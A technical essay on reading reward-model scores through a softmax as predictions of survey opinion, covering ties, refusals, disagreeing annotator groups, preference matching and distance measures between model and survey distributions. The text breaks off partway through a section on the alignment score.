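A neutral answer may also score well because a reward model learned which replies people like to get from a chatbot, and people with strong views may still like a neutral reply on a contested subject. One score for "neither a good nor bad thing" doesn't show which explanation is right. The analyst can learn a little by scoring more specific replies in its place, such as "it will make no difference", "the good and bad effects balance out" and "I don't know enough to say". If they all score about the same,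 the ambiguity hardly affects the softmax. If two of them differ by 1, the odds of the neutral answer against every other option change by a factor of 2.7 depending on the reading. The survey results can't show which reading is right unless people were asked why they chose "neither" or were offered "not sure" as a separate answer.

### Letting people say "about equal"

Neutrality also comes up when the training data are collected. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for an annotator who finds two responses equally good. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, faced this problem when teaching robots from people's choices between two movements, and added an "About Equal" option. Their model has a parameter δ, the smallest difference that people notice:

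P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (a − b)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + (a − b)))

The remaining probability goes to "about equal". When δ = 0, that probability is zero and the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper published a formula of the same form in 1967. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) identifies their formula as an ordered logit with symmetric thresholds. The score gap is the position on the scale, and "about equal" is the interval from −δ to δ.

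Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. A wins, B wins and ties have probabilities in the proportions

exp(a) : exp(b) : ν exp((a + b)/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. When the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is ν/(2 + ν). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Davidson's model satisfies Luce's choice axiom and the Rao-Kupper model doesn't. In Davidson's model, the odds between A and B are the same as if ties didn't exist.

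The choice between them affects the scale of the scores. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B, and each model is set so that equally good responses tie 24 percent of the time (δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.65). An analyst then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model after either dropping the ties or counting each as half a win for each response.

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0.62 | 0.57 |
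| About equal | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| B preferred | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Fitted gap, ties thrown away | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Fitted gap, ties as half wins | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Discarding ties is exactly right under Davidson's model but exaggerates the gap under Rao and Kupper's. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer is nearly right under Rao and Kupper's model but shrinks the gap by a quarter under Davidson's. Forcing annotators to choose has the same effect as half wins if they choose at random when they see no difference. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties are frequent in chatbot comparisons and that earlier work had used half wins. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that leaving ties out of the model biases the measured strength of preferences. It proposes a correction but leaves human-labelled data with ties to future work. An analyst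 who knows how a developer handled ties therefore has one more reason to fit a temperature.

Neither model is clearly better. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model unexpectedly fitted significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. The data were performance results for algorithms, with small differences counted as ties, so this finding may not apply to people judging text. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, users gave fewer wrong answers when they could say "about equal", but the tests with real people used forced choices.

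With more than two options, people who can't choose a single winner also have to say which ones are tied. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) treats every possible tie as a separate outcome. Three options have seven outcomes: three outright wins, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Four options have 15. The weight of a tie is the geometric mean of the tied options' weights, times a parameter for ties of that size. Among people who name a single winner, the shares still follow the softmax.

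That model would suit a survey that let people tick several answers, but it doesn't explain a "neither" that is itself one of the listed answers. Someone who can't choose between "a somewhat good thing" and "a very good thing" isn't neutral, because both answers are favourable.

### Refusals and dropped options

OpinionQA's answer options also include "Refused". Elle excluded it because it would have needed a different kind of evaluation from the other answers. Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the main comparison, rescaled the probabilities of the other answers to sum to one, and compared refusal rates separately.

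The rescaled shares correctly describe the people who answered. Treating these shares as the views of the whole group requires independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which implies that people who refused would have split like everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people get a question about a new law and 200 refuse. Of the other 800, 480 support the law and 320 oppose it, so the rescaled shares are 60 and 40 percent. If 40 of the 200 who refused support the law, true support is (480 + 40)/1,000, or 52 percent. If all 200 oppose the law but don't want to say so, support is 48 percent and most of the group opposes it.

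In general, the error is the refusal rate times the difference in support between those who answered and those who refused, here 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.08. Without any information about the refusers, true support could be from 48 to 68 percent, a range as wide as the refusal rate. If only 2 percent refuse, an analyst can usually ignore the error. Refusals matter more when groups refuse at different rates, because an apparent difference of opinion may then be a difference in willingness to answer. The same arithmetic applies when an analyst deletes "neither" or any other answer.

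Rescaling also hides how much probability the reward model's scores give to a refusal. Suppose the worry question, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, also has the reply "I would rather not answer". The softmax gives this reply 8 percent if it scores 0 and 38 percent if it scores 2.0. Deleting the refusal and rescaling the rest gives "very worried" 61 percent in both cases. The refusal probability is worth reporting next to the rescaled distribution, though a high one may show only that annotators liked chatbots to decline such questions.

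### Scores measured against rejecting everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build rejection into the training data. Annotators see one or more responses and may reject them all, which economists call taking the outside option. The model fixes the score of rejection at 0, so that

p(response i) = exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(rⱼ))

p(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(rⱼ))

The score rᵢ is then the logarithm of the odds of choosing response i over rejecting everything. This gives the scores the fixed zero point that ordinary reward models lack. Annotators accept a response with a score of 0 half the time when it is the only one on offer. Subtracting 3 from all four worry scores would leave an ordinary softmax unchanged, but here it raises the probability of rejection from 8 to 62 percent. The zero point still depends on the query, because people may demand more of a factual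 answer than of a poem.

The training data must keep rejections at their natural frequency. If a developer discards half of them to balance the dataset, every score rises by log 2, or 0.69, and a response that should have scored −0.5 appears acceptable.

The model is a softmax with one extra option, so it inherits independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If there is one response, with a score of −1, the probability of rejection is 73 percent. With four such responses it falls to 40 percent, even if they are near-copies that the same people would reject for the same reason. Rho and Lee call IIA a tolerable approximation in their setting and say that similar responses would need a richer model. In a nested logit with all the responses in one nest, the probability of rejection would fall more slowly as responses were added.

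Their experiment can't show whether people reject responses in this way, because it used a sentiment classifier on film reviews in place of human judgment. They simulated the choices by adding Gumbel noise to the classifier's scores and to a score of zero for rejection, so the data followed the model by design. On 1,000 test prompts, picking the best of 32 responses let through 210 that the classifier scored as unacceptable. Using two batches of 16 with a stricter cut-off reduced that number by 70 percent, to 63, but the gain came from the cut-off and the batches.

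Human data of this kind exist. According to Rho and Lee, annotators of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, and its developers removed those cases before training. A reward model trained on such labels could estimate how many people would reject a whole menu. To check the estimate, a survey would have to offer "none of these" as an answer, because refusals also include people who find the question too private or don't understand it. With an existing reward model, an analyst can only score a sentence such as "none of these answers fits my view" as one more option, and there is no particular reason to treat its score as the zero point.

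## One set of scores for people who disagree

Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. For any two options, half the people prefer one and half prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model fits these splits perfectly by giving all three options the same score, and the softmax then gives each option one third. But if a survey offered all three, A and C would get 50 percent each and nobody would choose B.

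In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair again splits 50/50, so the scores are equal and the softmax gives each option one third, which this time is correct. Because both populations produce the same pairwise data, a developer can't tell them apart by fitting scores, whatever the fitting method and however many comparisons they collect.

Many other populations produce these splits. Every pair splits 50/50 whenever each ranking is as common as its reverse, and B's share of first choices can then be anything from 0 to 50 percent. For example, it is 50 percent if half the people rank the options B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B.

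None of this matters when there are only two options. If 56 percent of people prefer one option to the other, a single score gap reproduces that percentage, whether people differ a little or a lot. With three or more options, the share of people who rank each option first depends on how each person's preferences across pairs combine, and the percentages for each pair don't contain that information.

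### Telling the populations apart

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), credits the general result to Qin and colleagues. When annotators differ, pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of annotator who made them. Identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses.

Recording who made each choice can do the same job. If everyone has a fixed ranking, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must rank the options A, B, C. Each of the other five rankings corresponds to a similar pair of answers, so two comparisons per person are enough to estimate how common every ranking of three options is. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the second only a third of them do. If ten people from the second population prefer A to B, the chance that they all prefer B to C is about 1 in 59,000.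 People who waver would have to answer more questions, and a developer who discards the annotators' identifiers can't use this method.

### An average of softmaxes is usually not a softmax

People don't need fixed rankings for the problem to arise. Suppose two groups of equal size each choose exactly as a softmax predicts, but with different scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
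| Group 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Whole population | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With all three options available, A is 1.5 times as popular as B. If C is removed, A's share becomes 0.74 in group 1 and 0.17 in group 2, or 0.45 overall, which puts B ahead with 0.55. The population violates Luce's version of IIA even though every person obeys it. This happens because most of C's supporters belong to group 2, which prefers B to A, so they mostly choose B when C is removed.

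With two groups, the odds between A and B stay the same only if both groups have the same odds between A and B, or if C is equally popular in both. Real groups will rarely meet either condition exactly. Economists use an average of softmaxes, called a mixed logit, because it allows this kind of substitution.

The pairwise choices in this example don't reveal the problem. B beats A 55 percent of the time, B beats C 55 percent of the time, and A and C tie. A Bradley-Terry model fits all three figures exactly if it scores B 0.19 higher than the others. The softmax over the full menu then gives B 0.38 and A and C 0.31 each, so the least popular option gets the highest probability. These choices would also pass the three-option test for additive log-odds.

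Other mixtures fail that test. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent every mixture of such models. In their example, one type of person gives three options the scores 1, 2 and 3, and an equally common type gives them 1, 2 and 4. A Bradley-Terry model requires a cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, to be as likely as its reverse. Here the probabilities are 4.8 and 4.9 percent, a difference so small that a developer would need an enormous dataset to notice it.

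### What a single score estimates

In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that, given enough data from people with hidden differences, standard training produces scores that rank the options by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues restate the result. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival a voter ranks below it. When normalised, it is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the option to an alternative drawn at random from the training data. This is the average win rate that determined the order in earlier examples.

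The softmax also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and these come from the win rates too. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each option's average predicted win rate over the comparisons that include it equals its actual win rate. If two populations have the same win rates on the same comparisons, they get the same scores, even if their first choices differ.

An option can have a high win rate because it is most people's second choice. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of equal size who score a long, a medium and a short summary. The first group scores the long summary 4, the medium one 1 and the short one 0. The second scores the short summary 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The third scores the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The medium summary beats each of the others 50.3 percent of the time, so it gets the highest fitted score and a softmax probability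 of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for each of the others. But if people chose among all three summaries according to a softmax of their own group's scores, only 22 percent would pick the medium summary, and 39 percent would pick each of the others.

The fitted score also differs from the average of people's own scores. Suppose half the population scores one option 2 points above another, and the other half scores them equally. The average gap is 1, which would make the better option win 73 percent of the time. But it wins 88 percent of the time in the first half and 50 percent in the second, or 69 percent overall, so the fitted gap is 0.80. Strong preferences affect the fitted gap less than they affect the average because a probability can't rise above 1.

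A developer also cannot recover the average score from anonymous choices. Suppose 56 percent of people choose response Y over response X. Everyone might prefer Y by 0.24. Or 90 percent might prefer Y by 0.5, while 10 percent find it offensive and prefer X by 10.5. The average gap favours Y by 0.24 in the first case and X by 0.6 in the second, but 56 percent choose Y in both. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about the annotators, no method can reliably rank options by their average score.

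They want that average because they are designing a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers. They show that only weighted sums of the groups' scores keep the options in the same order when a group's zero point, which is arbitrary, moves. Weighting every person equally then seems the natural choice, although they acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

To predict a poll, an analyst has to apply the softmax to each group's scores first and then average the probabilities. Applying the softmax to averaged scores instead gives the geometric mean of the groups' distributions, rescaled to sum to one, which penalises any option that some group strongly dislikes. In the two-group example, this gives A, B and C shares of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, while the poll shares are the ordinary means, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

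### The same people can produce different scores

If a population's choices fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, it doesn't matter which pairs the developer collects, as long as they connect all the options. In a mixed population, the choice of pairs can matter a lot. One example is the population whose majority preferences formed a cycle, where 25 percent rank the options A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and 35 percent rank them C, A, B. The table shows the softmax distribution after fitting a Bradley-Terry model to unlimited data on different sets of pairs.

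| Pairs in the training data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Only B–C and A–C | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Actual first choices | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Each option comes out as the favourite in at least one row, though nobody's preferences have changed. Leaving out a pair is an extreme case, but developers collect some comparisons far more often than others because they compare whatever responses their language model tends to write. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model largely avoids this problem because it learns each comparison separately.

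In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a developer draws from three responses at random for comparison, and raising the third response's share of the draws from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. This reversal would hardly change their softmax probabilities, because the two were almost tied to begin with, at 49.8 to 50.2 percent. But it would matter a lot to a developer who trains a chatbot to give whichever answer scores highest.

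### Running the softmax backwards

To see how often this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used the Pew Research Center's surveys. They divided the respondents by political leaning and calculated scores for each group by reversing the softmax, so each answer's score is the logarithm of its share of the group's responses.

They used these scores to compute how each group would choose between any two answers, combined the groups, and worked out how a reward model trained on those choices would rank the answers. They then looked for the smallest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons that would alter this ranking.

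Changing how often each answer was sampled for comparison could change the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys (20 percent), and the top answer in 136 (9 percent). In half of those 306, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. The other 80 percent of questions kept the same ranking however the comparisons were drawn, provided every answer sometimes appeared.

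In one survey, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Republicans and Republican leaners were 45 percent of respondents, Democrats and Democratic leaners were 48 percent, and people who leaned neither way or didn't give a party answer were 7 percent. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest win rate, although it was only the second or third most popular answer in each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score, and it came first among Republicans and second in the smallest group. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability was enough to change which answer had the highest win rate.

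The team chose this atypical question to illustrate a discrepancy. For most questions, the win rates and the average scores gave the same order. The team thinks this may be because the political groups often answered alike.

The pairwise choices in this study are also calculated, because Pew's respondents never compared two answers. The calculation assumes that a softmax holds within each group, which is doubtful for ordered answers like these. It also doesn't capture differences of opinion within a party.

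### Adding a third colour

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, studied the problem in a trained language model. They simulated a population in which three in five people prefer blue to red and red to green, while the rest prefer red to green and green to blue. They generated 2,048 pairwise choices of a favourite colour, trained a reward model on them, and then trained Google's Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, to maximise the reward.

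When red and blue were the only colours, the language model learned to answer "blue" almost every time. After the team added green, which was nobody's favourite, the model answered "red" almost every time, even though nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

The Borda counts explain the reversal. Red gets two points from each of its two supporters and one from each of the other three people, for a total of 7. Blue gets two points from each of its three supporters and none from the others, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. The paper describes this as a failure of IIA in Arrow's sense, which concerns how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings.

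A softmax makes the same mistake in a milder form. With only two colours, it gives blue exactly 60 percent. With three, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so the softmax gives red 51 percent, blue 38 percent and green 11 percent, although the true first choices are still 40 percent red, 60 percent blue and 0 percent green. Training then turned red's narrow lead into near-certainty, because a model that only maximises reward does best by always answering red. The penalty for drifting from the original model would normally limit this, and the paper notes that probabilities get close to 1 only when the penalty is negligible.

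Munos and colleagues describe a population in which this jump is even starker. Three types of people are almost equally common, and their combined preferences form a balanced cycle. A model that maximises reward always gives one answer if a particular type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives a different answer if that type is slightly more common. Softmax probabilities change smoothly, so reducing one type by 1 percentage point would raise the top answer's probability from 0.333 to about 0.337.

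Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training the model towards a maximal lottery. They prove that this is the same unbeatable mixture of answers that the Nash equilibrium method of Munos and colleagues finds. In their simulation, a model trained this way answered "blue" whether or not green was included. When the preferences formed a perfect cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time.

As before, this mixture doesn't predict poll results, since it gives blue nearly 100 percent when 60 percent of people prefer it. In the A-B-C example every pair is tied, so every distribution is a maximal lottery, including one that always answers B. The method uses only pairwise majorities, which don't contain the missing information.

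### Do score gaps shrink when people disagree?

Ideally, a pair that splits people 60/40 would get a score gap of 0.41, and one that splits them 80/20 a gap of 1.39. But a reward model is usually trained on only one label per pair, so it has to learn from the text which pairs divide people. Disagreement is common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent from two earlier projects with trained labellers.

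The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 study of diverging preferences by Michael Zhang and colleagues. According to Shirali and colleagues, it found that the Bradley-Terry model failed to distinguish responses preferred by all annotators from those preferred by only a majority. A large gap between the scores of two survey answers may therefore hide a substantial minority who prefer the lower-scoring one. This is compatible with the good calibration results for reward models, because a model can be well calibrated without identifying which pairs divide people.

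Work on ordinary language models gives some indirect evidence about whether the text reveals disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses, and the models had 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

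Asking a model to state the share directly worked much better than asking it repeatedly for the most likely label and counting the answers. Training for step-by-step reasoning on problems with checkable answers made the predictions worse where people were most divided. On items where at least a third of the annotators dissented, the reasoning models predicted the shares better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18 percent of comparisons, compared with 62 percent on a random sample, where many items had near-unanimous labels. On the chatbot preferences, adding five worked examples to the prompt never improved the predicted shares.

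These models include DeepSeek-R1 and others of its generation, so newer ones may perform differently. None of them was a reward model giving scores, but an analyst could test one directly with the same kind of data. The analyst would take pairs that several people have judged, group them by how the votes split, and compare the average score gap in each group with the gap that the split implies. With only three to five votes per pair, some pairs will get unanimous votes by chance, so the comparison should allow for that.

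### Separate scores for each group

The simplest remedy is to train a reward model for each group, or one model that takes the group as an extra input. The analyst applies a softmax to each group's scores separately, then averages the resulting distributions, weighting each by its group's share of the population. In the two-group example, this recovers 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 exactly.

Fitting separate scores for each group requires a group label for every annotator and enough comparisons from every group. If a developer has 60,000 comparisons and six equally large groups, each group has only 10,000. Using more groups leaves even fewer comparisons for each, while using fewer groups leaves more disagreement within each one, which is the original problem. If half of one group ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, that group's scores will still be equal.

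Shirali and colleagues tried to get the average score across groups from a single model. In their dataset, one person of each type judges every pair, and the model trains only on the pairs where all types agree. Suppose three types score response Y above the alternative by 2, 1 and −1.5. The odds that a unanimous pair favours Y are the product of the three types' odds, or exp(2 + 1 − 1.5) = 4.48. The logarithm of these odds is 1.5, and dividing it by three gives the average gap of 0.5.

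The method wastes most of the labels, since the three types in this example agree only 14 percent of the time. The team proves that with more than three types, no training loss of this kind can use the disagreements and still reach the right answer if it trains a language model directly, without separate reward models. When each type has its own reward model, every comparison is useful, but the developer has to train and store all the reward models.

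They also tested the unanimity method on about 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A standard reward model agreed with the true average score on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed on 93.9 percent. But the second model's labels required more judgments, because all three types of annotator kept judging a pair until they agreed. In addition, the goal was to match the average score, which a poll doesn't measure.

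### Mixtures and distributions over scores

When group labels are missing, a developer can try to infer the groups. A mixture model assumes a fixed number of types of annotator, each with its own scores and share of the population. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, refits the types' scores using those estimates, and repeats. EM-DPO, one such method for language models, learns the types and a separate model for each. Shirali and colleagues object that it is complex and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

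Pair probabilities often provide too little information to determine each type's scores and the types' shares. With two types and four options, there are seven unknowns: three score gaps for each type and one number for the shares. Four options provide only six pair probabilities. Five options provide ten pair probabilities for nine unknowns, so the count no longer rules out a unique solution, but it doesn't guarantee one. Several answers from each person, or rankings of three or more options, make the mixture much easier to identify.

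A smaller amount of linked data can still help. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate how much a score gap varies across people, then correct the predicted choice probability for that variation. Without the correction, the variation pulls the probability towards one half, as in the example where an average gap of 1 looked like 0.80. In a simulation with three types of people, standard training favoured the responses that suited the middle type. The corrected version favoured those that suited the two outer types, and these responses also had higher average scores.

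Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. In the A-B-C example, A and C might each score 2 for half the population and −2 for the other half, while B scores 0 for everyone. The wide distributions for A and C would show that people disagree about them.

But separate distributions don't capture the fact that the people who love A are the ones who hate C. If an analyst draws each option's score independently, A and C both get −2 a quarter of the time, and B wins. The predicted shares for A, B and C are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, although B's true share is zero. The analyst needs a joint distribution over all the options' scores, and estimating it also takes several answers from the same people. The 50/50 splits alone don't even determine how wide the distributions are, because distributions of any width fit them if they are symmetric around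 zero.

### Training a chatbot to match the softmax

The last remedy deals with the chatbot's output. Suppose 51 percent of labellers prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. A reward model can represent this split perfectly with a score gap of 0.04, but a language model that only maximises the score will always give the first response. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse", and show that it can occur even with a perfect reward model and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

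Their alternative, preference matching, aims to make the frequency of each response equal its softmax probability. Training maximises

average of (score of the response − log of its probability under the language model)

The second term, averaged over the model's responses, is the entropy of its output, which is higher when the output is more varied. In the 51/49 example, suppose the second response has a score of zero. Always choosing the first response gives 0.04 from the score and nothing from entropy. Choosing it 51 percent of the time gives 0.02 from the score and 0.69 from entropy, for a total of 0.71, which is the maximum. Xiao and colleagues prove that this term is essentially the only penalty, among those based on a response's probability, that always produces the softmax. Standard RLHF generally doesn't produce it, because its penalty also pulls the output towards the original model's.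 Stopping training early doesn't fix this, because the training converges to the wrong distribution.

The method needs no new preference data, but it had trouble with real text. There are vastly more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and a reward for variety makes the model more likely to produce meaningless ones. Perplexity, which is high when text looks unnatural, rose to over 2,300 for the small OPT-1.3B model, compared with about 7 under standard training. The team therefore changed the penalty to match the softmax only among responses that resemble natural language. On a measure of the distance between the chatbot's output and the reward model's softmax, this version improved on standard training by 41 percent for OPT-1.3B and 29 percent for Llama-2-7B.

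That measure assumes the reward model is correct. The method preserves the distribution the scores imply, and it can't recover information missing from the scores. In the A-B-C example, a chatbot with perfect preference matching would answer B a third of the time, even though nobody in the population would choose B. It would also share the softmax's problem with duplicates, giving more of its output to ideas that can be worded in more ways. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for questions without a single correct answer.

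Shirali and colleagues advise against using any trained model to represent what a population prefers, even if it combines people's scores correctly. In their view, such a model is a tool for making decisions, and the patterns it captures in people's choices may not reflect their underlying interests or values.

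## Measuring the distance to a group's answers

A softmax turns a reward model's scores into a distribution over the answer options. To compare that distribution with a group's survey answers, an analyst has to convert the answers into shares and choose a distance measure. Either choice can change which group the model seems closest to.

### Turning answers into shares

In most opinion surveys, each respondent picks one option, and the group distribution is the share of the group that picked each option. If the softmax probabilities describe a population, they should match these shares.

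Some datasets contain ratings instead. Suppose 100 people rate two replies out of 10. Sixty of them give reply A a 9 and reply B an 8, and the other forty give A a 2 and B an 8. So 60 percent of people prefer A, but its average rating is 6.2 and B's is 8. Dividing each average by the sum of the two gives A only 44 percent, which isn't the share of people who prefer it. The result also depends on where the rating scale starts. Adding 10 points to every rating would raise A's figure to 47 percent.

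Merzlyakova and colleagues had language models rate each answer on an agreement scale, rescaled the average ratings to sum to one, and compared the result with survey shares. An analyst who has only people's ratings should count each person's highest-rated option rather than average the ratings, and split the vote if several options tie.

Surveys also reach some people more easily than others, so pollsters give each respondent a weight. Suppose a group is half women and half men, but 70 of its 100 respondents are women. If 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are very worried, the unweighted share is 34 percent. Weighting the respondents so that women and men each count for half of the total gives 30 percent, the better estimate for the group. Santurkar and colleagues weighted respondents this way, and so did *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of language models with public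 opinion in Asia.

Weighting usually makes estimates somewhat less precise. As a rule of thumb, a weighted sample is as precise as an unweighted sample of (Σw)² / Σw² people, where w is each person's weight. The 100 people in this example give about the same precision as 84 unweighted respondents.

### How precise the shares are

The standard error of a share p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 30 percent among 100 respondents it is 4.6 percentage points, so the true share could easily be from 21 to 39 percent. With 84 respondents the standard error is 5.0 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.4.

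Even large polls contain small groups. The 15 Pew polls behind OpinionQA had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents each. A religious group that makes up 2 percent of the smallest poll has about 50 members, so if 30 percent of them choose an answer, the standard error of that share is 6.5 percentage points.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict groups' answers, includes only groups of at least 300 people from the large opinion surveys. It leaves out groups defined by two traits at once, such as women aged 30 to 49, because the samples would have been too noisy. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses much smaller groups in one of its three datasets. In that dataset, people rated how likely they were to read each of 235 books, and each group gave 18 answers per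 book. With 18 answers, a share of 30 percent has a standard error of 10.8 percentage points.

### Four ways to measure the distance

The mixed group is a hypothetical group in which 30 percent are very worried, 40 percent somewhat worried, 20 percent not very worried and 10 percent not at all worried. The table compares these shares with the softmax of the worry scores at T = 1. The running totals add up the shares from left to right.

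| | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Not very worried | Not at all worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Mixed group | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Running total, softmax | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Running total, mixed group | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gap between running totals | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Write p for the softmax probabilities and g for the group's shares. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

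TV = ½ Σ |p − g|

The total variation distance here is (0.31 + 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.07)/2, or 0.31. This means 31 percent of the group would have to change their answers to match the softmax. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and still works when a category is empty. But it treats a change from "very worried" to "somewhat worried" the same as a change to "not at all worried".

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence looks at ratios instead of differences:

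KL(g‖p) = Σ g log(g / p)

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.22 in the example. Fitting the temperature T to a group's shares means minimising this divergence, since the formula given earlier for full menus differs from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on T. The divergence rises sharply when a model gives very little probability to an answer that people do choose, and it is infinite if that probability is zero. At T = 0.5 the softmax gives "not at all worried" a probability of 0.002, although a tenth of the mixed group chose it. That answer alone adds 0.39 to the divergence, which is 0.89 at this temperature.

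KL isn't symmetric, and the reverse direction, KL(p‖g), becomes infinite if any option gets no votes in the sample. This can happen by chance. An option with a true share of 2 percent gets no votes in about 13 percent of samples of 100 people. Analysts can avoid the problem by adding a small number to every option, but the result then depends on the number they add.

The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with m, the average of the two:

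JSD = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(g‖m))

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, and it is 0.27 in the example. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers. Some researchers leave out the square root and report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.075 here. JSD can stand for either, so readers have to check which one a paper used.

The 1-Wasserstein distance does use the order. It imagines moving people along the scale until one distribution has become the other, and counts the average number of steps per person under the cheapest plan. For equally spaced answers, this is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

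W = 0.31 + 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.51

The largest possible value for four answers is 3, when everyone has to move from one end to the other.

Equal spacing is an assumption, as *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) acknowledges for its own scale-based score. People may see the step from "very worried" to "somewhat worried" as much larger than the others. To allow for unequal steps, an analyst can multiply each gap by the size of its step. If the first step counts as 2 and the other two as 0.5 each, the Wasserstein distance in the example rises from 0.51 to 0.72. If the middle step counts as 2 and the other two as 0.5 each, the distance falls to 0.46.

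Wasserstein distance can also miss differences in shape. When one distribution's running totals are all below the other's, the distance is the difference between their average positions on the scale. A polarised group with shares of 0.55, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30 has three times as many people who are not at all worried as the mixed group, but its average position is the same, and its distance from the softmax is again 0.51.

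Dividing each distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from one gives very different impressions of the same pair of distributions:

| Measure | Distance | Largest possible | One minus the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.31 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.51 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.075 | 1 | 0.92 |

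*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for security experts, found such a contrast in real data. Agreement between models and experts looked high on a Jensen-Shannon measure and much lower on a chi-square measure, which divides the squared difference for each answer by the share of experts who chose it. The models put too much probability on answers that experts rarely chose, and dividing by a small share magnifies such errors.

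Studies usually use Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and another measure for unordered ones. For these, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) use total variation, and Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. Using different measures is sensible, but it makes scores for the two kinds of question impossible to compare. Merzlyakova and colleagues also report a composite that is half Wasserstein and half Jensen-Shannon. It reflects both kinds of error, but a reader can't tell from the total which kind occurred. Reporting the measures separately, as *Mind the Gap* does with three of them, keeps that information.

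### The alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues introduced the alignment score in 2023 to compare nine language models with the US public and 60 groups within it. For each question they computed

1 − W / (N − 1)

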